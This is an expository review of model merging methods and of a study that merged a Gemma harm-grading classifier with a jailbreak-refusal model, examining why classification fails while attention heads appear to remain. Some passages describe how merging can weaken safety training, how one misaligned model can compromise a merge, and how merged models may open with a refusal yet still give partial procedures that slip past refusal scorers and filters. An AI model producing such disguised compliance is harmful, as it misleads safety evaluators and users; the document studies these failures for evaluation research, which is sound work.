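# Functional preservation and structural presence in merged neural networks

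## Model merging and the difference between a part that is present and a part that works

Model merging makes one neural network from several by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no joint training. The networks normally start as copies of a single *base model*. Developers fine-tune each copy, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to produce a *specialist* in, for example, mathematics or writing code. Merging combines the specialists' weights position by position into one network of the original size.

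A merged network can lack a specialist model's skill even when it contains the weight changes that produced that skill. This is easy to miss because the checks on a merge that take the least compute involve only the weights.

### The parts of a network

A neural network processes its input in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list, the *hidden state*, for the next one. Most of the computing is multiplication by *weight matrices*, tables of numbers that training adjusts. Each row of a matrix produces one output number by multiplying each input by the weight in its column and adding the products.

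Most weights in a language model do this kind of multiplication, as *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes. Some are in feed-forward blocks, which process the hidden state at each word separately. Others are in *attention heads*, which move information between words. Some of a head's matrices determine which earlier words count for the current one, and others determine what information the head passes along. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model that has 26 layers with four heads each, 104 in all.

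### Why people merge, and why a shared base matters

Merging is attractive because it saves compute. An ensemble runs every specialist model on every input and pools the predictions. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a merged model takes no more compute to run than one specialist. The simpler merging methods also need no training data, so people can combine specialists that others have published.

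Averaging two unrelated networks usually wrecks both. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one network may do the job of unit 212 in the other, and averaging by position mixes the wrong things. Copies of one base model keep the same order. They also stay close together, and closeness gives a guarantee of sorts. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the average of two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$: its loss (its error on some body of data) exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most

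$$\frac{\beta}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ caps how sharply the loss can curve. That is less comforting than it looks. Nobody has a useful value of $\beta$ for a large language model, and a loss averaged over much data can barely move while one narrow skill disappears.

### The merging rules

Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ for those of specialist $t$. The *task vector* is the difference, $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0$: everything that fine-tuning changed. The simplest rule, *Linear* averaging, takes the mean of $n$ specialists:

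$$\theta=\frac1n\sum_t\theta_t=\theta_0+\frac1n\sum_t\tau_t.$$

The right-hand form shows that when a single specialist changed a weight, the merged model keeps only $1/n$ of that change.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, made the strength adjustable. *Task arithmetic* computes

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on held-out data; setting $\lambda=1/n$ gives back the plain average. Their early results on image classifiers were very good. Merging two specialists kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

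*SLERP*, short for spherical linear interpolation, works on two models at a time. The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either would suggest, and SLERP avoids the shrinkage by moving along an arc:

$$\theta=w_A\theta_A+w_B\theta_B,\qquad w_B=\frac{\sin s\varphi}{\sin\varphi},\qquad w_A=\frac{\sin(\varphi-s\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors, and $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the merge lies along the arc from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$. As $\varphi$ approaches 0, $w_A$ and $w_B$ approach $1-s$ and $s$, and SLERP approaches a plain weighted average. This happened in the Gemma merge by Choudhary and colleagues because the weights were nearly parallel in every layer.

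*TIES* is a response to two ways in which averaging loses information. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, observed that a weight can matter to one specialist and hardly at all to the rest, whose near-zero changes then dilute it. Two specialists can also push the same weight in opposite directions. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the $k$% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the others to zero, giving $\hat\tau_t$. Keeping the top 20% cost the specialists almost nothing.
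2. Elect a sign: for each weight $p$, take $\gamma^p=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_t\hat\tau_t^p\right)$.
3. Merge: average only the entries whose sign agrees with $\gamma^p$, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by $\lambda$ and add it to $\theta_0$.

Suppose three specialists change a weight by 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The sum is positive, so TIES keeps 0.5 and discards the other two, although they outnumber it. Plain averaging would give about 0.07.

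*DARE*, from Yu and colleagues, thins task vectors at random. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$:

$$\hat\tau_t=\frac{(1-m_t)\odot\tau_t}{1-p},\qquad m_t\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each change survives with probability $1-p$ and grows by $1/(1-p)$, so its expected contribution to the row's output stays the same. The researchers could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss. Another rule, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then combines the thinned vectors. DARE relies on the changes being small. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly moved weights by less than 0.002; after continued pre-training, with changes around 0.03, the method stopped working.

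### How well merging works for language models

Merging randomly chosen specialists brings small gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public specialists for each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, merged random subsets, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Of six methods, only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, usually by less than 1%. Its merges of two specialists beat the base model about half the time, and its merges of six or more always did. TIES stayed close to the base model. Iso-C, a newer method that reshapes the combined task vector, got worse with more specialists and lost more than 5% on average with all twelve.

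The winning method, task arithmetic with $\lambda=1$, amounted to plain averaging because the merging software divided the summed task vectors by the number of models. Only a quarter of the individual specialists beat their own base model on the study's general benchmarks, so there was little improvement for a merge to combine. When Hitit and colleagues instead merged three mathematics and three medical specialists, the combined model did about as well in each subject as a merge of specialists in that subject alone.

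In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether each specialist's own skill survives merging. They trained five specialists from each base model, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use (calling external software in a format that a program can parse). They then divided each merged model's score by the relevant specialist's. Task arithmetic kept an average of 91% of the specialists' scores for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 96% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Despite the smaller model's high average, its tool-use score fell from 66.0 to 31.1.

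The "47% retained" figure overstates how much of the tool-use skill survived. The other four specialists, which had no tool-use training, score 29.7 or 29.8 on the same test, so the merge kept little more than one point of a 36-point advantage. Lack of capacity does not explain the loss, because a single network of the same size reached 66.1 on tool use after the researchers trained it on the specialists' outputs. That network did worse than the merge in mathematics and science, however, and its training took about ten hours, while task arithmetic took under a minute. On Llama-3.2-3B, all six merging methods scored below the specialists on all eight benchmarks, and the best kept 57% on average.

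Repairs can narrow the gap between merged models and their specialists. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) describes one that cut the average gap from 12.13 points to 5.77. *ResMerge* (2026) reports how well the worst-kept specialty survives as well as the average, and its method raised the worst-case figure from 83% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results also depend on how long the specialists train. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that plain averaging degrades sharply when specialists train for too long, while methods that thin the task vectors do best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point.

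Two of the failed answers that Cai and colleagues print come from Fisher merging, which scales each specialist's parameters by an estimate of how much each one matters to that specialist. Asked for the highest common factor of 36 and 24, the lowest-scoring of three such merges picked the right function and arguments and worked out the answer, 12. But it put the call in the wrong wrapper, so the parser treated it as ordinary text and the answer failed. A higher-scoring merge failed the same question in a similar way. We can't tell from the answers alone whether most of the tool-use skill survived the merge and one piece broke, or whether the specialist's contribution was lost entirely and the base model could already pick a function from the list in the prompt.

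### Present, and working

*Structural presence* means that a component, or the weight change that created it, is still identifiable in the merged model. *Functional preservation* means that the component still contributes to behaviour as it did in the specialist model. Choudhary and colleagues wrote that "structural retention does not imply functional preservation" after merging a harm classifier with a refusal model. The merged model still used the attention heads that the classifier needed, but it failed at classification.

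Researchers have three main tools for testing whether a component that is present also works. In *ablation*, they remove the component's output, or replace it with its average value, and measure what changes. If performance falls, the model depended on that component, at least under the test conditions.

In *patching*, researchers copy part of one model or run into another and see which behaviour returns. Activation patching copies a component's activation (its output on a given input), while weight patching copies its weights. If the specialist's version restores a skill that the merged model lost, that narrows down where the merged model went wrong.

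A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a hidden state. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains information about that property, but the model may not use it.

Structure can also be an unreliable guide to function during ordinary training. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tracked heads that come to attend to the first token of a text. In an early checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open language model, these heads showed almost none of this attention pattern, yet ablating them lowered accuracy far more than ablating matched controls did (by 6.1 standard deviations). In an early checkpoint of Pythia, another model, the pattern was present but ablation revealed no function. Judging function by the visible pattern can therefore produce both false negatives and false positives.

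### Three statistics on weights

Ablation, patching and probes need test inputs and computing time, but an *aggregate weight statistic*, one number that summarises many weights, needs only the model files. Three such statistics recur in work on merging.

The *L2 norm* of a vector is its length, $\|v\|=\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$. The norm of a merged model's update measures how far the model has moved from the base model, and can be used to detect gross damage. Hitit and colleagues found norms generally below 50 for task arithmetic and TIES, and from 100 to more than 300 for the two methods whose accuracy dropped most.

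*Cosine similarity* compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are mostly close to perpendicular, and Hitit and colleagues found the same for language models. Hitit and colleagues also computed the cosine layer by layer and found that, for a given pair of task vectors, it was positive in some layers and negative in others, which was not visible in the near-zero overall cosine.

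The *sign-conflict rate* is the share of weights that different task vectors push in opposite directions, usually leaving out changes below some small threshold. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between two trimmed task vectors, and the rate rose as they added models, up to eleven. Cai and colleagues use a weighted version, which counts a conflict for more where the tool-use specialist changed the weight more. If $a$ is that specialist's update and $S$ is the set of weights that the merged update moves the opposite way, the rate is

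$$\frac{\sum_{j\in S}|a_j|}{\sum_{j}|a_j|}.$$

### A weight row that survives and falls silent

For example, a row of a weight matrix with two inputs might be (100, 0) in the base model. Fine-tuning a specialist changes the row to (100, 1) so that it fires on the input (0, 1), where firing means an output above 0.6. The specialist's row outputs 100 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so it fires. Averaging the specialist with a model whose row is still (100, 0) gives a merged row of (100, 0.5), which outputs 0.5 on the same input and does not fire.

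The statistics look excellent. The row's norm moves from 100.005 to 100.001, and the cosine between the specialist's row and the merged row is about 0.99999. The task update goes from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), with a cosine of exactly 1 between them. There is no sign conflict because the second model did not change the row.

Averaging does halve the norm of the update, but it does so just as much in rows that keep working. Suppose fine-tuning had changed another row from (100, 0) to (100, 2), with the same function and the same threshold. Averaging gives (100, 1), which still fires.

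| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's weights | (100, 1) | (100, 2) |
| Merged weights | (100, 0.5) | (100, 1) |
| Norm, before and after | 100.005, 100.001 | 100.020, 100.005 |
| Cosine between the two rows | 0.99999 | 0.99995 |
| Cosine between the two updates | 1 | 1 |
| Norm of the update, before and after | 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| Merged output on (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fires? | No | Yes |

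By norm and cosine, the row that still works is the one that has changed more.

For the first row, SLERP gives almost exactly the plain average, so the row stays silent. TIES ignores the second model's zero and, with $\lambda=1$, restores the full (100, 1) if the change survived trimming. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to prevent the dilution caused by averaging in such zeros. DARE with $p=0.9$ deletes the row's only change nine times out of ten and otherwise multiplies it by ten. Its guarantee covers only the expected value, which is little help when a row depends on a single weight.

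The example is much simplified. Real rows have thousands of weights, real units seldom have a hard cut-off, and other units may compensate for one that fails. But it proves that these statistics can miss a failure completely, though how often they do so has to be measured.

The FusionEval results contain something close to a full-size example of this. With five specialists, plain averaging is task arithmetic with $\lambda=0.2$, and the task-arithmetic merge that Cai and colleagues selected for Qwen3-4B uses $\lambda=0.3$. Apart from rounding, the two merged updates point in the same direction, but the task-arithmetic update has 1.5 times the norm. This increase in norm accompanies a large gain on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.4 to 67.5, and a small loss on tool use, from 33.8 to 31.1.

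Cai and colleagues also checked whether any of the three statistics tracks tool use. The statistics seemed to track it within Fisher merging. Across four settings, the weighted sign-conflict rate fell from 42.5% to 20.7%, and the settings with smaller norms and higher cosines had better tool-use scores. The pattern did not hold across methods. TIES had less sign conflict than two DARE merges (28.9% against about 33%) but did no better, and one Fisher merge beat a DARE merge despite a lower cosine with the tool-use specialist. These comparisons rest on a quick screening test of only 51 tool-use questions, so the finer rankings are somewhat uncertain.

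## A harm classifier merged with a refusal model: attention heads remain but classification fails

The case for separating presence from function in merged language models relies heavily on one small experiment with two safety skills. Choudhary and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade how harmful a medical question is and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two in four ways. Every merged model refused well but graded badly, although about half to two-thirds of the attention heads that the classifier needed still seemed to matter. The drop in grading performance is large and clear, but the evidence from the heads is much weaker because choosing heads at random would have given nearly the same numbers.

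### Two ways to answer a harmful question

*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind the classifier, a set of more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm. Four language models wrote equal numbers of prompts for each level, and the researchers then removed near-duplicates and added rewrites that disguise the intent. A question about fair rules for allocating intensive-care beds is level 0, or harmless. Asking how to exaggerate symptoms to get admitted sooner is level 1. Asking how a doctor could talk a patient into off-the-books surgery is level 2, and asking how a hospital administrator could systematically overbill insurers is level 3.

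The refusal model was trained on WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples built around *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a harmful request past a model's safety training. Choudhary and colleagues trained both specialists with the same settings, adjusting every weight with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, three passes through the data and 16 examples per step. But the classifier had only 9,000 examples, so it trained for about 1,700 steps, compared with about 49,000 for the refusal model.

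They merged the two specialists with equal weight using *mergekit*, Arcee AI's open-source toolkit. DARE-TIES, one of the four methods, applies DARE and then TIES. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
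| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Relative to the base model's scores, the Linear merge kept 88% of the gain from refusal training and 16% of the gain from classifier training. The DARE-TIES merge kept 95% and less than 1%, respectively. It behaves almost exactly like the refusal model, including in refusing about a quarter of harmless prompts.

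The classifier refuses only 0.8% of jailbreaks, far fewer than the base model. It probably replies with a harm grade, which does not count as a refusal. So the classifier and the refusal model learned different replies to the same kind of prompt, and a merged model will usually give one or the other. This makes the pair a hard test for merging and makes a low grading score hard to interpret.

### Earlier work on safety in merges

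Much of the earlier work examined whether merging weakens a model's safety training. In this experiment, refusal mostly survived. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a case where safety faded, after two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were each merged with their own base model. As the share of base weights grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to around the base models' level, roughly 43 to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly moved. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, but no theorem guarantees this, because a network halfway between two others in weight space need not behave like something in between.

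Merging can also reduce the safety loss caused by fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning does this with no extra safety data. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), also cited by Choudhary and colleagues, found that one misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. Song and Zheng recommend checking whether alignment holds at different levels of capability, because an overall safety score can hide differences between them.

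Refusal rates can also overstate safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) documents merged models that open with a refusal and then give general strategies or part of a procedure anyway, often with toxicity scores too low to trigger a filter. A scorer that looks mainly for refusal phrases would count those answers as safe. The refusal rates of 81 to 85% in the Gemma merges therefore show that the models still produce refusals, but are weaker evidence that they withhold what they should.

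### What the weights looked like

The two task vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so by that measure they should hardly interfere. But the refusal update is four or five times as large as the classifier's, with per-layer norms of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35.

Both updates are tiny compared with the base model's own weights. In every layer, the cosine to the base model stays above 0.99987, an angle of less than one degree. Since the two updates are nearly perpendicular to each other, the angle between the specialists is only slightly larger, with a cosine of at least about 0.9997. Above 0.9995, mergekit treats two sets of weights as parallel and averages them linearly. SLERP therefore gives the same result as Linear, apart from rounding, and the table effectively contains only three different merging methods.

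When TIES merges only two specialists and their changes to a parameter have opposite signs, the sign vote chooses the sign of the larger change. Choudhary and colleagues found that the refusal model's sign was chosen in 73.5% of these conflicts. They suggest that trimming also favours the larger update, but TIES trims each task vector separately and keeps the same share of both. DARE also drops entries from both at the same rate. The bias in these methods comes from the sign vote and from the larger values that go into the final sum.

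This plausibly explains why the classifier did worst under TIES and DARE-TIES. Linear merging has no vote, so the classifier's failure under that method needs another explanation.

### Did the larger update drown out the smaller one?

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, offer a geometric argument. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be perpendicular task vectors, with $\delta=\|\tau_1\|/\|\tau_2\|$. Then their sum satisfies

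$$\cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},\qquad \cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_1)=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

Averaging the two update vectors gives the same direction as adding them. For the Gemma pair, where the refusal update is four or five times as large as the classifier's, the merged update has a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the refusal update and only 0.20 to 0.24 with the classifier's. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model will act like the specialist with the larger update and lose the other's knowledge.

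The geometry does not establish that conclusion. Adding a long vector at right angles to a short one lowers the cosine between the sum and the short vector, but removes none of the short vector. In the Linear merge, the merged update's component along the classifier's direction is about 52% as long as the original classifier update, compared with 50% if the refusal update were zero.

The approximation that Yoshida and colleagues use makes the same point about outputs. For small changes, a network's output on an input $x$ shifts by roughly $\tau\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$, the update multiplied by the output's sensitivity to each weight. For an equal average of the classifier and refusal updates, $\tau_c$ and $\tau_r$, that is

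$$\tfrac12\,\tau_c\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)+\tfrac12\,\tau_r\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The classifier's term does not depend on the size of $\tau_r$. A large refusal update can impair classification only through its own term, by changing the outputs on medical prompts. It may well do so here, because the refusal model learned to answer harmful prompts differently. The impairment would then depend on how the update affects the outputs on those medical prompts, which its norm indicates only roughly.

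Experiments on image models do support using norms as a warning sign. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight classification tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the task vectors five to seven times longer. They then merged one model that had a long task vector with seven ordinary ones, repeating this for each of the eight tasks. With the smaller of two CLIP versions, average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.1% under TIES and from 85.5% to 49.2% under WUDI-Merging, the largest drop among the seven methods tested. One exception was Iso-CTS on the larger version, where accuracy went from 90.4% to 90.8%.

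They repaired this by shrinking the long vector to the average length of the others and then briefly training that specialist to imitate its original outputs. This brought TIES back to 73.1% and WUDI-Merging to 84.4%. They advise against stretching the short vectors instead. Image specialists kept their accuracy over a wide range of shrinking, but tripling an update made every one worse than the original CLIP model.

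*Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other vision tasks. Merging worked best for the two tasks whose task vectors had the smallest and most similar norms, and worse when some task vectors were much longer than others. Because those two tasks had norms that were both small and similar, the comparison can't show which property helped. The paper proposes a simple baseline, NormAvg, which rescales every task vector to the smallest norm before averaging.

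In the CLIP experiments, however, low confidence hurt TIES more than mismatched norms did. TIES fell to 54.5% when Yoshida and colleagues merged specialists trained with label smoothing, which makes a model's predictions less confident. A short training run on 9,000 examples might also leave a harm classifier less confident, but no one has measured confidence for the Gemma pair.

### The rerun with matched data

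To test the effect of the refusal model's much larger training set, Choudhary and colleagues retrained that model on 9,000 examples and repeated all the merges with the same classifier.

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model, 9,000 examples | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
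| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

They read this as causal support for the size explanation, but note that the new refusal model is also weaker at refusing, so size and skill changed together. The results look more mixed. The DARE-TIES merge did reverse. It previously refused strongly and did no grading, and now it does some grading and refuses about as much as the base model. It refuses 29.2% of jailbreaks and answers 92.4% of benign prompts, compared with 28.7% and 92.9% for the base model. But DARE drops weights at random, and the study gives only one result for each merge, so the experiment would be worth repeating with different random choices.

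Shrinking the refusal update did not improve the classifier's performance under Linear, SLERP or TIES. Under Linear, the grading score fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. If the refusal update had been suppressing the classifier, shrinking it should have improved classification.

It is also unclear how much smaller the update became. The share of weights that refusal training moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, which the study describes as a roughly 40-fold drop. This measure covers only the few unusually large changes, and the study reports no norms for the new refusal model, so the ratio of four or five to one may have disappeared or only narrowed.

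Halving the classifier's update could explain the Linear results more simply. Both runs did this, and both scored between 10 and 13%. If half an update is too little for this skill, as it was for the weight row that became inactive in the previous section's worked example, the size of the refusal update hardly matters. *MAGIC* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It argues that the strength of a task's features in each layer is roughly proportional to the length of the task vector there, and it shows that restoring a specialist's full task vector in a layer strengthens the features.

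A quick test would be to merge the classifier with the unmodified base model, which would halve the classifier's update without adding any refusal training. If the merged model classifies well, refusal training caused the original loss; if it scores 12%, halving the update did. Yoshida and colleagues' image models tolerated shrunken updates well, but they only had to pick the best match from a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model also has to write the label in the right form. Choudhary and colleagues leave a different control to future work, merging the original pair after matching their norms.

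In all four original merges, the skill with the larger update norm survived and the other mostly disappeared. The near-zero cosine did not indicate that this would happen. Because all four merges used the same pair of specialists, the norms identified the surviving skill in only one independent case, with two possible outcomes, and the comparison was made after the results were known. The CLIP experiments make the norm difference more credible as a warning sign. Choudhary and colleagues' statement that the damage is invisible to aggregate weight statistics is hard to reconcile with their own explanation of the damage as a difference in norms.

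### The search for necessary heads

The claim about attention heads rests on a search for *necessity masks*. A mask assigns a one or a zero to each of the model's 104 heads. A zero means the head is ablated by replacing its output with its average over 128 sample prompts. The search looks for the mask with the fewest ones that keeps performance within 3% of the intact model. It starts with one mask, makes randomly altered copies, keeps the best and repeats.

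The search ended with 76 heads for the classifier and 63 for the refusal model, and 46 heads were in both masks. That leaves 30 heads that only the classifier needed, 17 that only the refusal model needed and 11 that neither needed.

Choudhary and colleagues then ran the search on each merged model and counted how many of the specialists' heads reappeared. Linear kept 13 of the 30 classifier-only heads and 14 of the 17 refusal-only heads, which looks like selective damage to the classifier. TIES was similar, with 13 and 13. SLERP kept 20 classifier-only heads and 12 refusal-only heads. DARE-TIES reversed the pattern, keeping 18 classifier-only heads and 5 refusal-only heads. Every merged model also relied on a few heads that neither specialist had needed. When the heads shared by both specialists are included, each merged mask contained 49 to 65% of the classifier's 76 heads. Choudhary and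 colleagues concluded that the heads were still in place but their merged weights no longer performed classification.

### How many heads chance would keep

A mask that contains most of the model's heads will contain many of the classifier's heads whatever they do. Linear's mask has 64 heads out of 104. A random set of that size would include about 62% of any other set, so it would include about 47 of the classifier's 76. The actual number was 42. The same calculation works for all four merges and for both specialists:

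| Merge | Heads in its mask | Classifier's 76: kept | Expected by chance | Refusal model's 63: kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64 | 42 (55.3%) | 46.8 (61.5%) | 43 | 38.8 |
| SLERP | 66 | 49 (64.5%) | 48.2 (63.5%) | 41 | 40.0 |
| TIES | 54 | 37 (48.7%) | 39.5 (51.9%) | 37 | 32.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 60 | 47 (61.8%) | 43.8 (57.7%) | 34 | 36.3 |

Counts from random masks would typically vary by a little over two heads in either direction. Linear's count differs most from chance, by about twice that amount, but it is below chance and so doesn't support a claim that heads were retained. The figures for refusal are no more informative, since DARE-TIES refuses jailbreaks most often but has the fewest of the refusal model's heads.

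Even the two specialists' masks overlap about as much as two random sets would. The masks contain 76 and 63 of the 104 heads, so the expected overlap is $76\times63/104\approx46.0$, and the observed overlap is 46. In the matched-data run, both masks had 62 heads, and the expected overlap was 37 and the observed overlap 36.

The search also gives inconsistent results. Linear and SLERP produced nearly the same weights, so their masks should match, but they differ by at least 12 heads. The survival rate for classifier-only heads is 43% under Linear and 67% under SLERP. This 24-point difference is more than half the size of the main evidence for selective damage, the 39-point gap under Linear between classifier-only heads (43%) and refusal-only heads (82%).

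The classifier gives a second check because Choudhary and colleagues did not retrain it for the matched-data run. Its mask had 76 heads in the original analysis and 62 in the new one. If 62 heads are enough, at least 14 of the original 76 were not needed. Choudhary and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they report one mask per model and describe its exact positions as one valid solution among others. This is a general difficulty with ablation, which a later section discusses. But their survival rates depend on those positions. Running ten searches per model and testing whether random masks of the same size also preserve performance would show how much of the pattern is real.

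### Necessary for what?

Even if the masks had been perfectly repeatable, a "necessary" head would be hard to interpret in a model that can't do the task. The TIES merge gets 0.6% of harm levels right. If the search had been required only to keep that score within three percentage points, it could have ablated all 104 heads and passed. It kept 54, so it must have been constrained by a different measure, most likely refusal. The study says the masks preserve "task performance" but doesn't name the task for the merged models.

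A head could then appear in the classifier's mask because it helped with grading and in the merged model's mask because it helps with refusing. The match would show that both models use the same position in the network, but not that the classifier's mechanism was still there or that merging had corrupted it.

The masks also leave out the feed-forward blocks and the embeddings, the table that turns words into the first hidden state. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), embeddings account for 302 million of the 1B model's roughly one billion parameters. The heads are not fully separate either, because the four in each layer share one set of keys and values, two of the three things a head computes from each word.

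At least for Linear, the masks are not needed to show that a classifier's weight changes can remain in a merged model without preserving its function. Averaging by construction leaves half of the classifier's update in every head and every feed-forward block, yet the grading score fell from 77.0% to 12.7%. The study establishes this for one pair of specialists at one mixing ratio, but it does not show that the failure occurs inside the heads.

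### Do merged models have specialised heads?

The idea that each skill depends on its own heads has some support elsewhere. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, studied specialists made from Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each weight change by

$$s_i=(\Delta w_i)^2\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a record, left over from training, of how strongly the loss responded to that weight. They kept the top 40% of changes for mathematics, code and instruction following. In layers 17 to 31, the weights that carry information into and out of the heads fell into two regions. In one, the three specialists had kept mostly the same changes, and in the other almost none in common. The researchers take this as strong evidence that some heads specialise while others serve every task. It comes from patterns in the weights, though, and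 they did not ablate the heads to check.

Their results also count against measuring importance by size alone. The largest changes were in the matrices that determine which words a head attends to. The score above favoured the matrices that determine what a head passes on, and in the first layer it discarded 99% of the changes to one of the matrices that determine attention. When the researchers kept only 1 to 5% of the instruction-following specialist's changes, choosing them by this score instead of by size improved performance by 0.10 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An update's norm adds up the large changes even though they may not matter much.

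Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, measured activity instead. They ran four Qwen2.5-1.5B specialists on sample inputs and ranked feed-forward units by how much each one added to the hidden state. In the middle layer they show, the top fifth of units for different tasks barely overlapped. Two random fifths would share about 11% of their combined units, so the tasks' top units were more separate than chance would predict, unlike the Gemma masks. They found that many attention heads are active on every task, so they ranked heads by how far their activity on one task departs from the average across tasks. This ranking will tend to pick different heads for different tasks almost by design.

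Their practical result is more persuasive. Before merging, they reset low-ranked heads and units to the base model's values. This raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic across 20 image tasks from 61.4% to 65.3% and improved all seven other methods they tried, some by less than a point. Selecting whole components by what they do evidently removes some harmful interference. It would be worth trying on the Gemma pair, where removing the refusal model's changes to units that hardly respond to refusal prompts might help the classifier.

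*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025) reports a contrasting result from masking one head at a time in language models that others had fine-tuned to handle inputs such as images. Masking any of the tested heads substantially reduced performance, most of all in the early layers. The paper concludes that this kind of fine-tuning changes the whole network and not just a few heads. The Gemma classifier stayed within 3% of its normal performance with 28 heads ablated at once, or 42 by the later search. The tasks differ, and the ablation methods may too, which matters because replacing a head with its average output disrupts the network less than deleting it. Neither result justifies assuming that harm grading is located in a particular set of heads.

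Choudhary and colleagues found the dropped heads scattered through all depths of the model and concluded that merging degrades classification broadly. But with masks this unstable, one would expect scattering whether the damage was broad or local. A more direct test would add back part of what the classifier lost and see whether grading returns. *HR-Merge* (2026) does this with image models, measuring how much of a task's accuracy returns when the merged model regains the top 10% of that task's residual, the difference between the task's own update and the merged one. With 14 tasks, the full method raised the worst task from 78.0% to 81.9% of its specialist's accuracy. If a similarly small patch restored grading in Gemma, the failure would be local.

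### A score far below guessing

A classifier that always answered "level 2" would get about 25% of the harm levels right, since the four levels are roughly equally common. All four merged models score below that, as do the base model (0.3%) and the refusal model (0.8%).

These scores are most likely so low because the models usually give no valid label, not because they judge poorly. A model that always gave a valid label would have to avoid the correct answer systematically to be right only 0.6% of the time. The base model never learned the required format, and the refusal model declines or writes ordinary prose. The merged models may be doing the same.

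The linear merge's 12.7% accuracy has at least two possible explanations. The model might label one prompt in six and be right 77% of the time, as often as the original classifier, or it might label half the prompts but guess at random. The study does not report how often the merged models produced a label, so we cannot tell whether the linear merge kept the classifier's grading ability or lost it.

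The results depend heavily on the choice of score. Chen and colleagues designed CARES to judge whether a model accepts a request, responds with caution or refuses. Their Safety Score gives full credit for refusing any prompt at levels 1 to 3 and none for refusing a harmless question. A model that refused every prompt would get a Safety Score of about 75% but zero on the four-way accuracy that Choudhary and colleagues used.

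The merged models also still partly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The linear merge refuses 81% of jailbreaks and 19% of benign prompts. Some coarse recognition of harm must survive to produce that difference, though it could come entirely from the refusal model. It is not known whether the finer four-level scale survives.

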